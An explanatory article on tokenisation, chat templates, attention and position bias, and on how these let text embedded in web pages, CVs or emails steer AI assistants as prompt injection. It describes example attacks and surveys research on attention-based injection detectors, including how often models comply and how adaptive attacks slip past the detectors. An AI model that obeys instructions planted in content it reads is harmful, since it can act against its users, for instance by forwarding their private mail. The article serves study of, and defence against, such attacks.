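# How language models weigh the parts of their input, and why context assembly and tokenisation allow prompt injection

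## From messages to one sequence of tokens

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which are assistants that can also operate other programs to fetch web pages, search a mailbox or run code. Before each reply, software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier replies and any web pages or emails the assistant has fetched into one continuous sequence. The model works from this sequence, not from the separate messages shown on screen. Prompt injection, in which a sentence on a web page steers the assistant as though its user had typed it, depends on this arrangement.

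### What a model does with a sequence

The sequence consists of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, turns a string into tokens before the model processes any of it. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. In *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer for the security company HiddenLayer, "Why is the sky blue?" becomes six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The space before a word is part of that word's token. "You are a helpful chatbot." becomes seven tokens because "chatbot" is split in two.

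Write the sequence so far as t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. For every token v in the vocabulary, the model computes a probability

P(tₙ₊₁ = v | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

which is how likely v is to come next given everything before it. Software around the model picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on a sequence that is now one token longer. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds of this. How the model combines the earlier tokens into a prediction is the business of attention, a mechanism that gives each earlier token a weight.

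The context is the whole token sequence that the model reads when it produces its next token. Apart from the context, the model has only its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that if someone deletes an exchange from the context, the model continues as if it never took place, and if someone rewrites one of the assistant's earlier replies, the model continues from the new version.

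A base model, which has only had its first training on a mass of text, simply continues whatever text it is given. Ye and colleagues recall that in 2020 GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might respond to the question "What is 1+1?" with another similar question. People got round this by typing speaker labels into their prompts, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training text contained plenty of dialogue, so an answer was likely to follow the second label. With ChatGPT in 2022, the labels became markers that software inserts and users cannot edit. Developers also train the base model further on conversations laid out with these markers, which makes it far more likely to reply than to ramble on. The model is still continuing a sequence of tokens, though. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes the chat as "still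 just a sequence of tokens".

### Roles and chat templates

A role is the labelled source of a stretch of context. Five roles are in common use. The system role holds the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which usually come first. The user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. The reasoning role holds the intermediate working that many recent models write before they answer. The tool role holds tool output, which is text that a program returns to the model, such as a web page, a file or an email.

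Role names vary between developers. In its guide to the gpt-oss format, OpenAI reserves "system" for technical settings such as the current date and puts the developer's instructions under a role called "developer". Reasoning in that format is a channel of the assistant role, not a separate role. These differences are mostly cosmetic, but they can confuse anyone comparing different developers' documents.

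The chat template is the fixed format that joins a list of messages, each with a role and content, into one sequence. It puts a role marker before each message and usually another after it. The markers contain control tokens, which are reserved for signalling structure and are not meant to arise from ordinary text. Each model needs the template it was trained with. Hugging Face describes two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, whose markers differ completely, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. The template often adds the opening of an empty assistant message at the end of the sequence. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

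OpenAI's guide prints a full case with a tool in it. A user has asked about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model is ready to answer, its context contains, in this order:

- a system message with the date and some settings;
- the developer's message, which asks for a friendly tone and describes three functions the model may call;
- the user's question;
- the model's own note that it needs the weather function;
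- its call to that function, with the city filled in;
- the function's answer, sunny and 20 degrees;
- the opening of a new assistant message, still empty.

The model wrote a function call and stopped. The application then ran the function, appended the result under the tool role, and ran the model again on the entire string, including the reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to drop the old reasoning from the next round once the assistant has given a final answer. The application therefore partly determines what the context contains, and the contents can change from one reply to the next.

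The application also chooses the labels. In the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) noted that the application always sets a message's role and the model does not generate it. The same document used the user role both for input from end users and as a catch-all for data that a developer wanted to give the model. A role label therefore records the channel through which text arrived, not who wrote it. For example, a shop's product page may contain the shop's own description, an advertiser's copy and two hundred customer reviews, all of which reach the model under the single label "tool".

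### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from a source without authority that a model follows as an instruction. The name dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, abandoned the task because the passage contained an instruction to write something else. He then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt that the passage might contain directions meant to trick the model, but GPT-3 still followed the passage. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a post on his software blog, considered this a security hole because companies were already building products by pasting users' text onto a prepared prompt.

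He took the name from SQL injection. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor who types the right characters can get the database to execute them. Sending the command and the input separately prevents this, because the database engine then doesn't treat the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads people who know the older problem. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model has no such internal division and only predicts the next token. This description of the basic operation is correct, but it leaves open how far training can get a model to treat differently labelled stretches of text differently. Developers do train for this, and the results have to be measured.

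Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, a distinction that the US standards institute NIST also uses (Swaney, 2024). In direct injection, the user types the text, for instance to get a shop's chatbot to drop a rule in its system prompt. In indirect injection, the text is hidden in material that the model reads on someone's behalf, and whoever wrote it may have no access to the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI assistant to score CVs against a list of requirements. One candidate's CV contains an invisible line asking for approval. The recruiter types nothing unusual and probably never sees the line.

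A model can mistake text in its context for an instruction even when no attacker put it there, though attackers make prompt injection much more frequent and sophisticated. In June 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of his own programs. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application searches a collection of documents and pastes the best matches into the context next to the question. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered in the character of a witty gerbil. The search had found nothing relevant, so it returned the closest match it could, a passage in some release notes that showed a sample prompt about playing a gerbil. The sample was there to illustrate a command-line option, but the model followed it as an instruction.

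In March 2024 Willison tried to distinguish "prompt injection" from "jailbreaking", two terms people often use interchangeably. He defined jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety restrictions built into the model itself, typically by a user who wants something the model would refuse. Prompt injection targets an application, and it requires that somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text. Jailbreaking a chatbot mostly produces an embarrassing screenshot, whereas prompt injection against an email assistant can lead it to do anything its tools permit, such as forwarding private mail to a stranger.

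Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, as Willison grants. Some safety rules are in the system prompt rather than trained into the model, so a user who overrides that prompt does both at once. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as injection only when the user's text imitates a role with more privilege, for example by posing as the system prompt. This definition differs slightly from Willison's, but both include indirect injection.

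Willison's practical reason for separating the terms is more useful. A filter trained on jailbreaks screens for requests that are harmful in themselves. A request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a given address is harmless, and an assistant should carry it out when its user makes it. It becomes an attack only because it arrives inside somebody else's email, so no filter can identify the attack from the wording alone.

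### A web page of 3,000 tokens

A small example makes the proportions concrete. An assistant has a system prompt of 60 tokens. Its user types a request of 12 tokens, asking for a summary of a web page. The application fetches the page, which is 3,000 tokens long, and 20 of those tokens form an instruction that someone has embedded in it, telling the assistant to do something other than summarise. Leaving out the role markers and the assistant's own call to the browser, the context looks like this:

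| Position in the context | Text | Role | Tokens | Share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | System prompt | system | 60 | 2.0% |
| 61–72 | Request for a summary | user | 12 | 0.4% |
| 73–3,072 | Web page | tool | 3,000 | 97.7% |
| somewhere within 73–3,072 | Embedded instruction | tool | 20 of the 3,000 | 0.7% |

The model reads all 3,072 tokens before it begins its response, which may not be the requested summary. The developer and user, the two parties entitled to give instructions, account for 72 of those tokens, about one in 43. The embedded instruction takes up an even smaller share, though it is longer than the user's request. If anything, the example overstates the developer and user's share. Ye and colleagues reproduce the input of an agent that has just opened an Amazon page, and they had to cut about nine-tenths of the page to make the picture legible.

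No marker separates the embedded instruction's 20 tokens from the other 2,980 on the page. The template put one marker before the page and one after it. It could not have marked the instruction separately, because the application that filled in the template had no information that the instruction was there. If the model treats those 20 tokens differently from the rest of the page, the difference must come from the tokens themselves, the tokens around them and the model's training.

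### Influence, perceived source and authority

A summary that ignored the page would be worthless, so the page must have a great deal of influence, meaning that changing or removing parts of it would change the output. If the page gives a price of 40 euros, the summary should give 40 euros, and if the page gave 50, the summary should too. Even the embedded instruction may properly have some influence, since a careful assistant might mention that the page contains a line addressed to AI systems. However, the page should have no authority to set the assistant's task.

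People decide which instructions should take priority over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such decision, a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level and uses the levels to settle conflicts. But the model may internally represent text marked "tool" as if it came from the user. It could then apply the chain of command faithfully and still obey the wrong party.

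Text can also have undue influence on a model without giving a command. Ye and colleagues suggest that the enthusiastic tone of a shopping page might make an agent more enthusiastic too, and so more likely to recommend the product. They offer this as a conjecture with almost no research behind it so far. If they are right, a rule about whose orders count would not prevent this influence, because the page gives no orders.

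These failures are hard to tell apart from a model's output alone. Several studies that Ye and colleagues cite moved an instruction from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. The models may have misjudged where the instruction came from, or they may have identified its source correctly but ignored the ranking of roles. Success is also hard to interpret. If an assistant summarises the page without following the instruction in the 20 tokens, it may have recognised them as web page text, which has no authority to give orders. It may equally have been trained on many similar requests and learned to refuse that wording, in which case a rephrased version could still work.

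## Attention weights and what they say about influence

In the web page example, attention gives each of the 3,072 tokens a weight and combines them into a prediction. The weights carry information about what influenced the output, but a large weight on its own is weak evidence that a token influenced it. They are easy to mistake for a record of influence because they add up to one and anyone with access to the model's internals can read them. Several research groups have explained prompt injection by treating the weights as such a record, and have built detectors on that explanation.

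### One attention head, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the context and updates these vectors layer by layer. In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's vector to another's.

An attention head is a single unit of this operation. It does the same calculation for every token, but the last token matters most here, because the model predicts the next token from the last one's vector. With n tokens in the context, the calculation goes like this:

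1. The head multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix, a grid of numbers that training has fixed. The result is the query, q.
2. It multiplies the vector of every token j, including the last, by two more matrices. This gives each token a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ.
3. It gives each token a score, sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d. The dot product q · kⱼ multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries. Without the division by √d, scores would tend to grow with the number of entries.
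4. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).
5. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights: a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. A final matrix converts the sum to the full length of a token's vector, and the model adds it to the last token's vector.

The query and key therefore determine how much the head takes from a token, and the value determines what it takes. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

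At each token, the head uses only that token and the ones before it. A system prompt at the start therefore has the same vectors whatever a later web page contains, but the page's vectors can include information from the system prompt.

### Many heads, many layers

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head has its own matrices, so a token may get most of the weight in one head and almost none in another. After the heads, each layer runs a feed-forward network, which processes every token's vector separately. The heads and the feed-forward network both add their results to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and a head's addition to it the head's "write". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into probabilities for the next token.

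Information can therefore reach the last token in stages. In layer 5, the closing words of the web page might pick up information from part of the embedded instruction. In layer 20, a head might then give those closing words a large weight when updating the last token. The layer-20 weights would be large for the end of the page, although the information came from the instruction in the middle.

### What the formula leaves out

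The exponential function never reaches zero, so softmax gives some weight to every token the head can attend to. A model can make the weight on a piece of text tiny, but it can't exclude the text through softmax alone.

The standard attention formula also has no term for who wrote a token or whether its author may give orders. Role markers affect attention only because they are tokens with vectors of their own, and training may have adjusted the matrices so that text after a "tool" marker gets different keys from text after a "system" marker. The strength of this effect depends on the training. Some experimental designs add a learned gate to attention to make this distinction.

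Suppose that some head gives all 3,072 tokens in the example equal scores. Each part's share of the weight then equals its share of the context. The system prompt gets 60/3,072, about 2%, and the page gets nearly 98%. Now let the system prompt's tokens score higher than all the others by Δ. Their share becomes

60·exp(Δ) / (60·exp(Δ) + 3,012).

The system prompt's share reaches one half when 60·exp(Δ) = 3,012, which requires a lead of Δ = ln(3,012/60), or about 3.9. With a page ten times as long, the lead must be about 6.2. The lead needed to hold the same share grows only with the logarithm of the page's length.

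A token's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Suppose the system prompt keeps its lead of 3.9, which gave it half the weight, but the 20 tokens of the embedded instruction now score 5.0 above the ordinary text. The system prompt, the embedded instruction and the remaining text then each get about a third of the weight. The system prompt's share falls from a half to a third even though its own scores haven't changed. Real scores vary from token to token and are also affected by position, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

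### Why a large weight may have a small effect

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure influence by deleting tokens from the context and recording the drop in the log-probability of the output. In the web page example, let Y be a response that carries out the embedded instruction. The influence of its 20 tokens on Y is

log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without the 20 tokens).

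If deleting them cut the probability of Y from 0.5 to 0.001, the log probability would fall by ln 500 (about 6.2), which can be calculated without attention weights.

A token's attention weight can differ from its influence partly because, in step 5, a head multiplies the weight by the token's value. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value close to zero therefore adds almost nothing. Many heads put much of their weight on the first token of the context, for reasons that have little to do with that token's meaning. Even a large addition may have no effect on the output if later layers don't use it or another head cancels it out.

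Heads also differ greatly in what they attend to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. The response listed his three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put large weights on exactly those three numbers, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the three heads' weights would obscure the one useful pattern.

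Even a sharply focused head may be dispensable. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two heads in the first layer of TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Both were equally focused, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none. TabPFN isn't a language model, but its heads work on the same principle.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a language model's internal vectors to insert a false name. (The paper calls this "injection", but it is unrelated to prompt injection.) Certain heads still attended to the true name in the prompt at least as strongly as before, yet they wrote the false name to the residual stream. Small attention weights can also matter. On an unaltered prompt, attention from the last few positions made up only 6–8% of all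 attention to the true name, but in a 7-billion-parameter model it carried most of the causal effect.

Attention weights can still help estimate influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated the weight from each head as a separate piece of evidence. They deleted random parts of the context in a set of training examples, measured the effects, and learned a coefficient for how far to rely on each head. For a new example, the method only has to multiply each head's weight by its coefficient and add up the results. Its estimates were about as reliable as those from methods that run new deletions for each example, which needed several times as much computation. Simple averages over all heads were sometimes quite inaccurate.

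### Testing causes inside the model

Deleting text from the input shows whether that text affected the model's output. To find out which parts of the model were involved, researchers change its internal computations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses two common methods. Ablation sets the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. Mean patching replaces each of those outputs with its average over runs on a contrasting set of inputs. If the model's output changes, the heads had an effect under that intervention.

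The paper uses both ablation and patching because neither gives a complete answer. After an ablation, other heads may compensate, so an important head can look unimportant. A patch that restores some behaviour doesn't prove that the patched heads could produce it alone, since the rest of the model is still running.

Experiments of this kind have found cases where attention patterns drive the output. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies how persuasive text changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers changed the output of an early layer, recorded the resulting attention patterns in certain later heads, and copied only those patterns into a run without the change. This reproduced a substantial part of the effect on the answer.

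The link between attention and behaviour is less clear for jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that coarse statistics about where attention went did not explain whether a model complied with a harmful request. Turning the output of important heads up or down, or nudging their attention, had weak and inconsistent effects. Removing carefully chosen heads reduced compliance much more and mostly preserved the model's behaviour on harmless requests. The heads therefore influenced compliance, even though summary statistics of their attention did little to explain it.

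### How attention shifts under an injection

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) compared the last token's attention on inputs with and without an injection. In some heads of Llama 3 8B, much of the weight moved from the developer's instruction to the injected one, which they called the distraction effect. They also tested several styles of attack, from a bare instruction added to the data to a combination of tricks. Those with higher success rates left less total attention on the original instruction.

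In these prompts, the original instruction came before the data, so its keys were identical with and without the attack. Its loss of weight must come from a change in the last token's query, from competition from the new tokens, or from both. The worked example shows that competition alone can produce a drop.

Their detector, Attention Tracker, measures the drop with a focus score. For one head, let A(I) be the last token's total attention to the instruction and A(D) its total attention to the data. The score is

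A(I) / (A(I) + A(D)).

The paper gives the score as A(I) alone, but *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports that the public code uses the ratio. The detector averages the score over a few chosen heads and flags the input if the average falls below a threshold.

To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a copy of each with a simple injected command. A head qualifies if its average attention to the instruction on the clean sentences, minus k standard deviations, is higher than its average on the attacked sentences plus k standard deviations. They set k to 4, and only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 qualified, or roughly three out of 1,024.

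The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless input. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. On a public set of short injections from the company deepset, the chosen heads in Llama 3 reached 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Setting k to 5 left so few heads that AUROC fell to 0.869. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on deepset and a second collection.

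These figures are impressive for a method that adds almost no computation, but they come from correlations. Hung and colleagues attribute the success of injections to the distraction effect, and their experiments don't rule out a common cause of both. A forceful instruction might attract attention and also change the output by some other route.

### Where the model settles on compliance

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, tested causes directly. They gave five models a system prompt for a fictional company's customer service agent and then 300 queries, some of which tried to override the prompt. Whenever a model complied with an attack, they reran the model and replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the average vector from runs in which the model had resisted. They repeated this for every layer and recorded how often the model resisted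 with each layer's vector replaced.

In Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, replacements up to layer 18 had little effect. From layer 19 the effect rose sharply, and at layer 24 about nine in ten compliant responses turned into resistant ones. Random vectors of the same size had far less effect. A simple classifier could distinguish attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first, so the information that an attack was present was available well before the layers where replacements had much effect on the response.

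Replacing only the output of the attention heads in layer 24 worked in 21% of cases, against 90% for the whole vector. The signal was already in the residual stream when it reached layer 24. Only attention moves information between tokens, so earlier heads must have carried the attack's content to the last position. The attention map of layer 24, the most decisive layer, therefore leaves out most of the attack's influence.

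The clean result depends on simple test conditions. On more varied attacks from public collections, the replacement changed only about 12% of responses, although it still worked best in the late layers. Wen and colleagues also built 600 cases of indirect injection, in which an average from resistant runs on the same material did no better than a random vector. In a separate pilot with 44 compliant cases, an average from direct attacks changed 95.5% of responses. Changing a single token's vector had a weaker effect in reasoning models and in agents, which matter most for indirect injection.

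### Present, successful or merely worded like an instruction

A model can receive an injection and ignore it, so a detector that flags every injection will block many inputs that the model would have handled correctly. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two simple classifiers on essentially the same ratio as Attention Tracker, computed for every head. One predicted whether an injection was present, and the other, trained only on attacks, predicted whether the model would follow it.

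Across six models and four tasks, the presence classifier detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score was much worse at predicting which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.707, while the classifier trained to predict success reached 0.953. The two classifiers used largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence classifier used about 10 and the success classifier used between 100 and 300. A few distracted heads may be enough to reveal an injection, but the evidence that it will succeed is spread across many more.

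On one task with the weakest system prompt, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks unaided. Attention Tracker would have rejected all 322 of those inputs, while BASIS, which rejects an input only when both classifiers agree, rejected 12.4% of them. BASIS let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the total. It did worse against an adaptive attack with access to its internal scores, where 24% of 50 test inputs got past the defence and succeeded.

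*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. It uses 2,000 indirect injections per model and 1,000 harmless inputs, and splits the injections by whether the model followed them. The table gives the AUROC against the harmless inputs for four of the signals.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
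|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield is a classifier that reads the last token's vector at one layer and is trained on labels that mark only whether an injection is present. Gupta and Tembey used J-lens, an Anthropic method that translates internal vectors into words, to look for concepts related to attacks. PIShield and J-lens both did better on attacks that failed, while Attention Tracker did better on attacks that succeeded, as did a measure based on role probes, which estimate the role that the model's internal state assigns to a token. Pooling failed and successful attacks hides this difference on Qwen, where Attention Tracker scores 0.794 and PIShield 0.793.

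Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections are easy to recognise and easy to resist, so a signal of recognition is strongest when the attack fails, while attention to the untrusted text is closer to the process by which the text shapes the response. This is plausible, but the exposure probe was trained to detect whether an agent had encountered an injection, regardless of the outcome, and it still did better on successful attacks. A model can also recognise an injection and fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite work on Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which this probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but acted without defending against it.

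The successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording. To make the test harder, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that included an extra sentence presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These replacements made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal could have scored well there partly by responding to the added sentence. On Qwen they made up only 53 of 800, yet Attention Tracker showed the same pattern, so the replacements probably don't fully explain it.

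A detector might also respond to anything phrased as a request. A recipe may include an instruction to preheat the oven, and an assistant summarising it should not treat this as an attack. The harmless inputs that Gupta and Tembey print include a request to a web service and an extract from Jordanian labour law. Neither is a request to the assistant, so a detector could separate them from attacks and still have this weakness. Wen and colleagues came closer to a fair test with 100 harmless queries that used the vocabulary of injections. On these, a classifier on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B scored 0.993 and a standard text classifier scored 0.709, so the internal signal evidently reflected more than suspicious words. An attack optimised against the layer 24 classifier still cut the share of injections it caught from 100% to 48%, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

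### Long tool outputs

Most of these tests used fairly short inputs, whereas an agent often reads long, heavily structured tool outputs. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly in Llama 3. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injections hidden in tool results. With heads chosen on synthetic sentences, as in the original method, its average AUROC across five small models was 0.97 on deepset but 0.57 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing. The focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped.

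Part of the reason may be that the method keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls under attack. Nearly all the informative heads in Qwen2-1.5B behaved this way on deepset, but on AgentDojo about 42% of heads shifted towards the instruction, so the method discarded whatever information they held. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each a positive or negative coefficient. After training on AgentDojo examples, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker with the same training data, but it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on other collections.

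The AgentDojo part of the study used 25 samples from one set of tasks and 26 from another, so its figures are uncertain. It also compared attacks with harmless inputs without separating successful attacks from failed ones. Attention Tracker scored poorly on failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's tests, so some of its decline on AgentDojo may come from injections that the models ignored.

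## Why the beginning and end of the context count for more

In the examples so far, a token's attention weight depended on its own score and those of the other tokens, but its position in the context also matters. Position bias is a difference in influence that comes from where text is placed rather than from its content. Plots of influence against position are often U-shaped, with high values at both ends of the context and low ones in between. Three parts of the transformer help produce this shape. Causal masking favours the beginning, while residual connections and position encoding mostly favour the end.

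### Causal masking and the first token

The causal mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. Over several layers, this rule alone is enough to shift influence towards the beginning. In a three-token example where every head gives equal weight to each token it can use, the first layer leaves the first token's vector unchanged, makes the second an even mixture of the first two tokens, and makes the third an even mixture of all three. In the second layer, the third token mixes these three vectors equally, and all of them contain the first token. The first token therefore contributes 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or about 61%, of the third token's new vector, while the second contributes 28% and the third 11%.

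Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with enough layers the first token takes everything. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of token i's final vector that comes from token j, found by multiplying the attention weights of all layers together. As the number of layers grows, Pᵢ₁ approaches 1 for every token i. After t + 1 layers, the share of any later token j is at most

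C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. Because softmax never gives a weight of zero, every token takes at least a share ε from the first token in each layer, and the first token takes nothing from the others in return.

The theorem assumes limits on the size of the matrices that produce queries and keys, and on the combined effect of the value matrices. These conditions guarantee the minimum weight ε. The network in the proof is also much simpler than a language model, with one attention head per layer, no position encoding, no feed-forward networks and no residual connections.

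### The formula for equal weights

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the exact curve for heads that weight all available tokens equally. This is roughly how a network behaves before training, when its queries and keys are random. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the context and H the number of layers. In a long context, the density of influence on the last token is

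ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer the density is 1 everywhere, so every part of the context counts equally. With two layers it is ln(1/x), and the first fraction a of the context gets a share of

∫₀ᵃ ln(1/x) dx = a · (1 + ln(1/a)).

For the first 2%, this gives 0.02 × (1 + 3.91), or about 9.8%. For the last 2%, it gives 1 − 0.98 × (1 + ln(1/0.98)), or about 0.02%. The first 2% therefore has almost 500 times as much influence as the last 2%. In the web page example, the system prompt occupies roughly the first 2% of the context.

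The imbalance grows sharply with more layers. The first 2% gets 45% of the influence with four layers and 95% with eight. A language model that worked this way would struggle to answer a question, because the user's latest words would barely affect the reply. Yet real models have dozens of layers and answer questions well. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, cite this mismatch as an objection to the 2025 theorem and report that Wu and colleagues had already called it an open problem.

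### How residual connections restore the end

The explanation so far leaves out the residual connection, which adds a head's output to a token's existing vector rather than replacing it. Chowdhury's second formula represents this by weighting attention by α and the existing vector by 1 − α in each layer.

Suppose there are two layers and α is one half. A quarter of the total influence bypasses attention in both layers and stays on the last token. Half passes through attention once and spreads evenly over the context. The remaining quarter passes through attention twice and follows ln(1/x). Adding these up gives the right-hand column below.

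| Part of the context | Share without residual connections | Share with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| First 2% | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| Middle 2% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Last 2% | 0.02% | 26% |

Nearly all of the 26% belongs to the last token. Before that token, influence falls steadily from the beginning, so the formula gives a slope with a spike at the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues criticise this shape because measured curves are broader. They add that a fixed α only postpones the collapse. The share that never leaves the last token after H layers is (1 − α)^H. After 24 layers, this is less than a ten-millionth with α at 0.5 and about 29% with α at 0.05.

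They therefore let the weight of attention vary by layer and proved a more general result under similar assumptions. If the attention weights of infinitely many layers add up to a finite total, later tokens keep some influence. If the total grows without limit, the first token ends up with all the influence, as in the 2025 theorem. No real model has infinitely many layers, so the result doesn't determine which case applies to it, but it does suggest measuring how much mixing builds up over the model's layers.

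### Position encoding

The attention formula does not account for the distance between tokens, so developers add information about position. Many current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are.

Wu and colleagues analysed the case where a query and a key point in nearly the same direction before rotation and where the model mainly uses the entries that rotate slowest. The weight then falls roughly as exp(−c·d²·θ²), where c is a constant, d is the distance between the query and the key in tokens, and θ is the slowest rotation per token. The decline is gradual because θ is typically around 1/10,000.

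Another method, ALiBi, subtracts m from the score for every token of distance. Within a single layer, this always favours nearer tokens. Over several layers, the causal mask counteracts this by favouring earlier tokens, and the most influential distance after t layers is t/(eᵐ − 1). With m at 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and about 190 after 20.

Chowdhury argues that position encoding isn't needed to explain the U-shape. An untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with 24 layers, had almost the same influence curve with and without RoPE. Rotating a random vector produces another random vector, so RoPE has no systematic effect on an untrained network. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result, which assumes that queries and keys already line up, and that takes training.

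### What trained models show

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For 1,000 web texts, each 256 tokens long, they calculated how strongly the probability of the predicted next token would respond to a tiny change in each input token's vector. The average curves of influence against token position were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end than in the middle.

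They then measured the gap between these curves and theoretical ones as the average distance that influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text, to turn one curve into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the distance was 0.62 for the theory without residual connections and 0.09 for their own. They also strengthened or weakened attention's contribution in six models. Influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, which is better evidence of a cause than a close match between curves would be.

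Their theory takes each layer's mixing weights from the trained model, so Chowdhury calls it partly circular. Chowdhury measured the influence of each position in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B and again in the trained version, using 200 texts of 2,048 tokens. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. The trained model also showed sharp peaks wherever two unrelated documents met, even with no separator between them. Training had made the model sensitive to changes of content but hadn't flattened the overall curve. Chowdhury claims more broadly that ordinary training doesn't overcome the bias, but one small model is limited evidence for that.

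The training data may matter as well. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favoured the beginning more strongly. Accuracy was higher at both ends than in the middle only when the training answers were always first or last. Ordinary writing often puts important points at the beginning and end, so language models might learn this bias from text, though Wu and colleagues leave that question open.

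The best-known evidence that the middle counts for less is also about accuracy. In 2023, as Chowdhury recounts, Nelson F. Liu and colleagues gave models including GPT-3.5 and Claude a question and several documents, and varied the position of the document needed to answer it. The models answered best when that document came near the beginning or end, an effect now called "lost in the middle". Those models are long out of date. Also, an influence curve doesn't directly predict accuracy, since a model may need only a little influence from the right sentence to answer correctly. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues derive one from the other.

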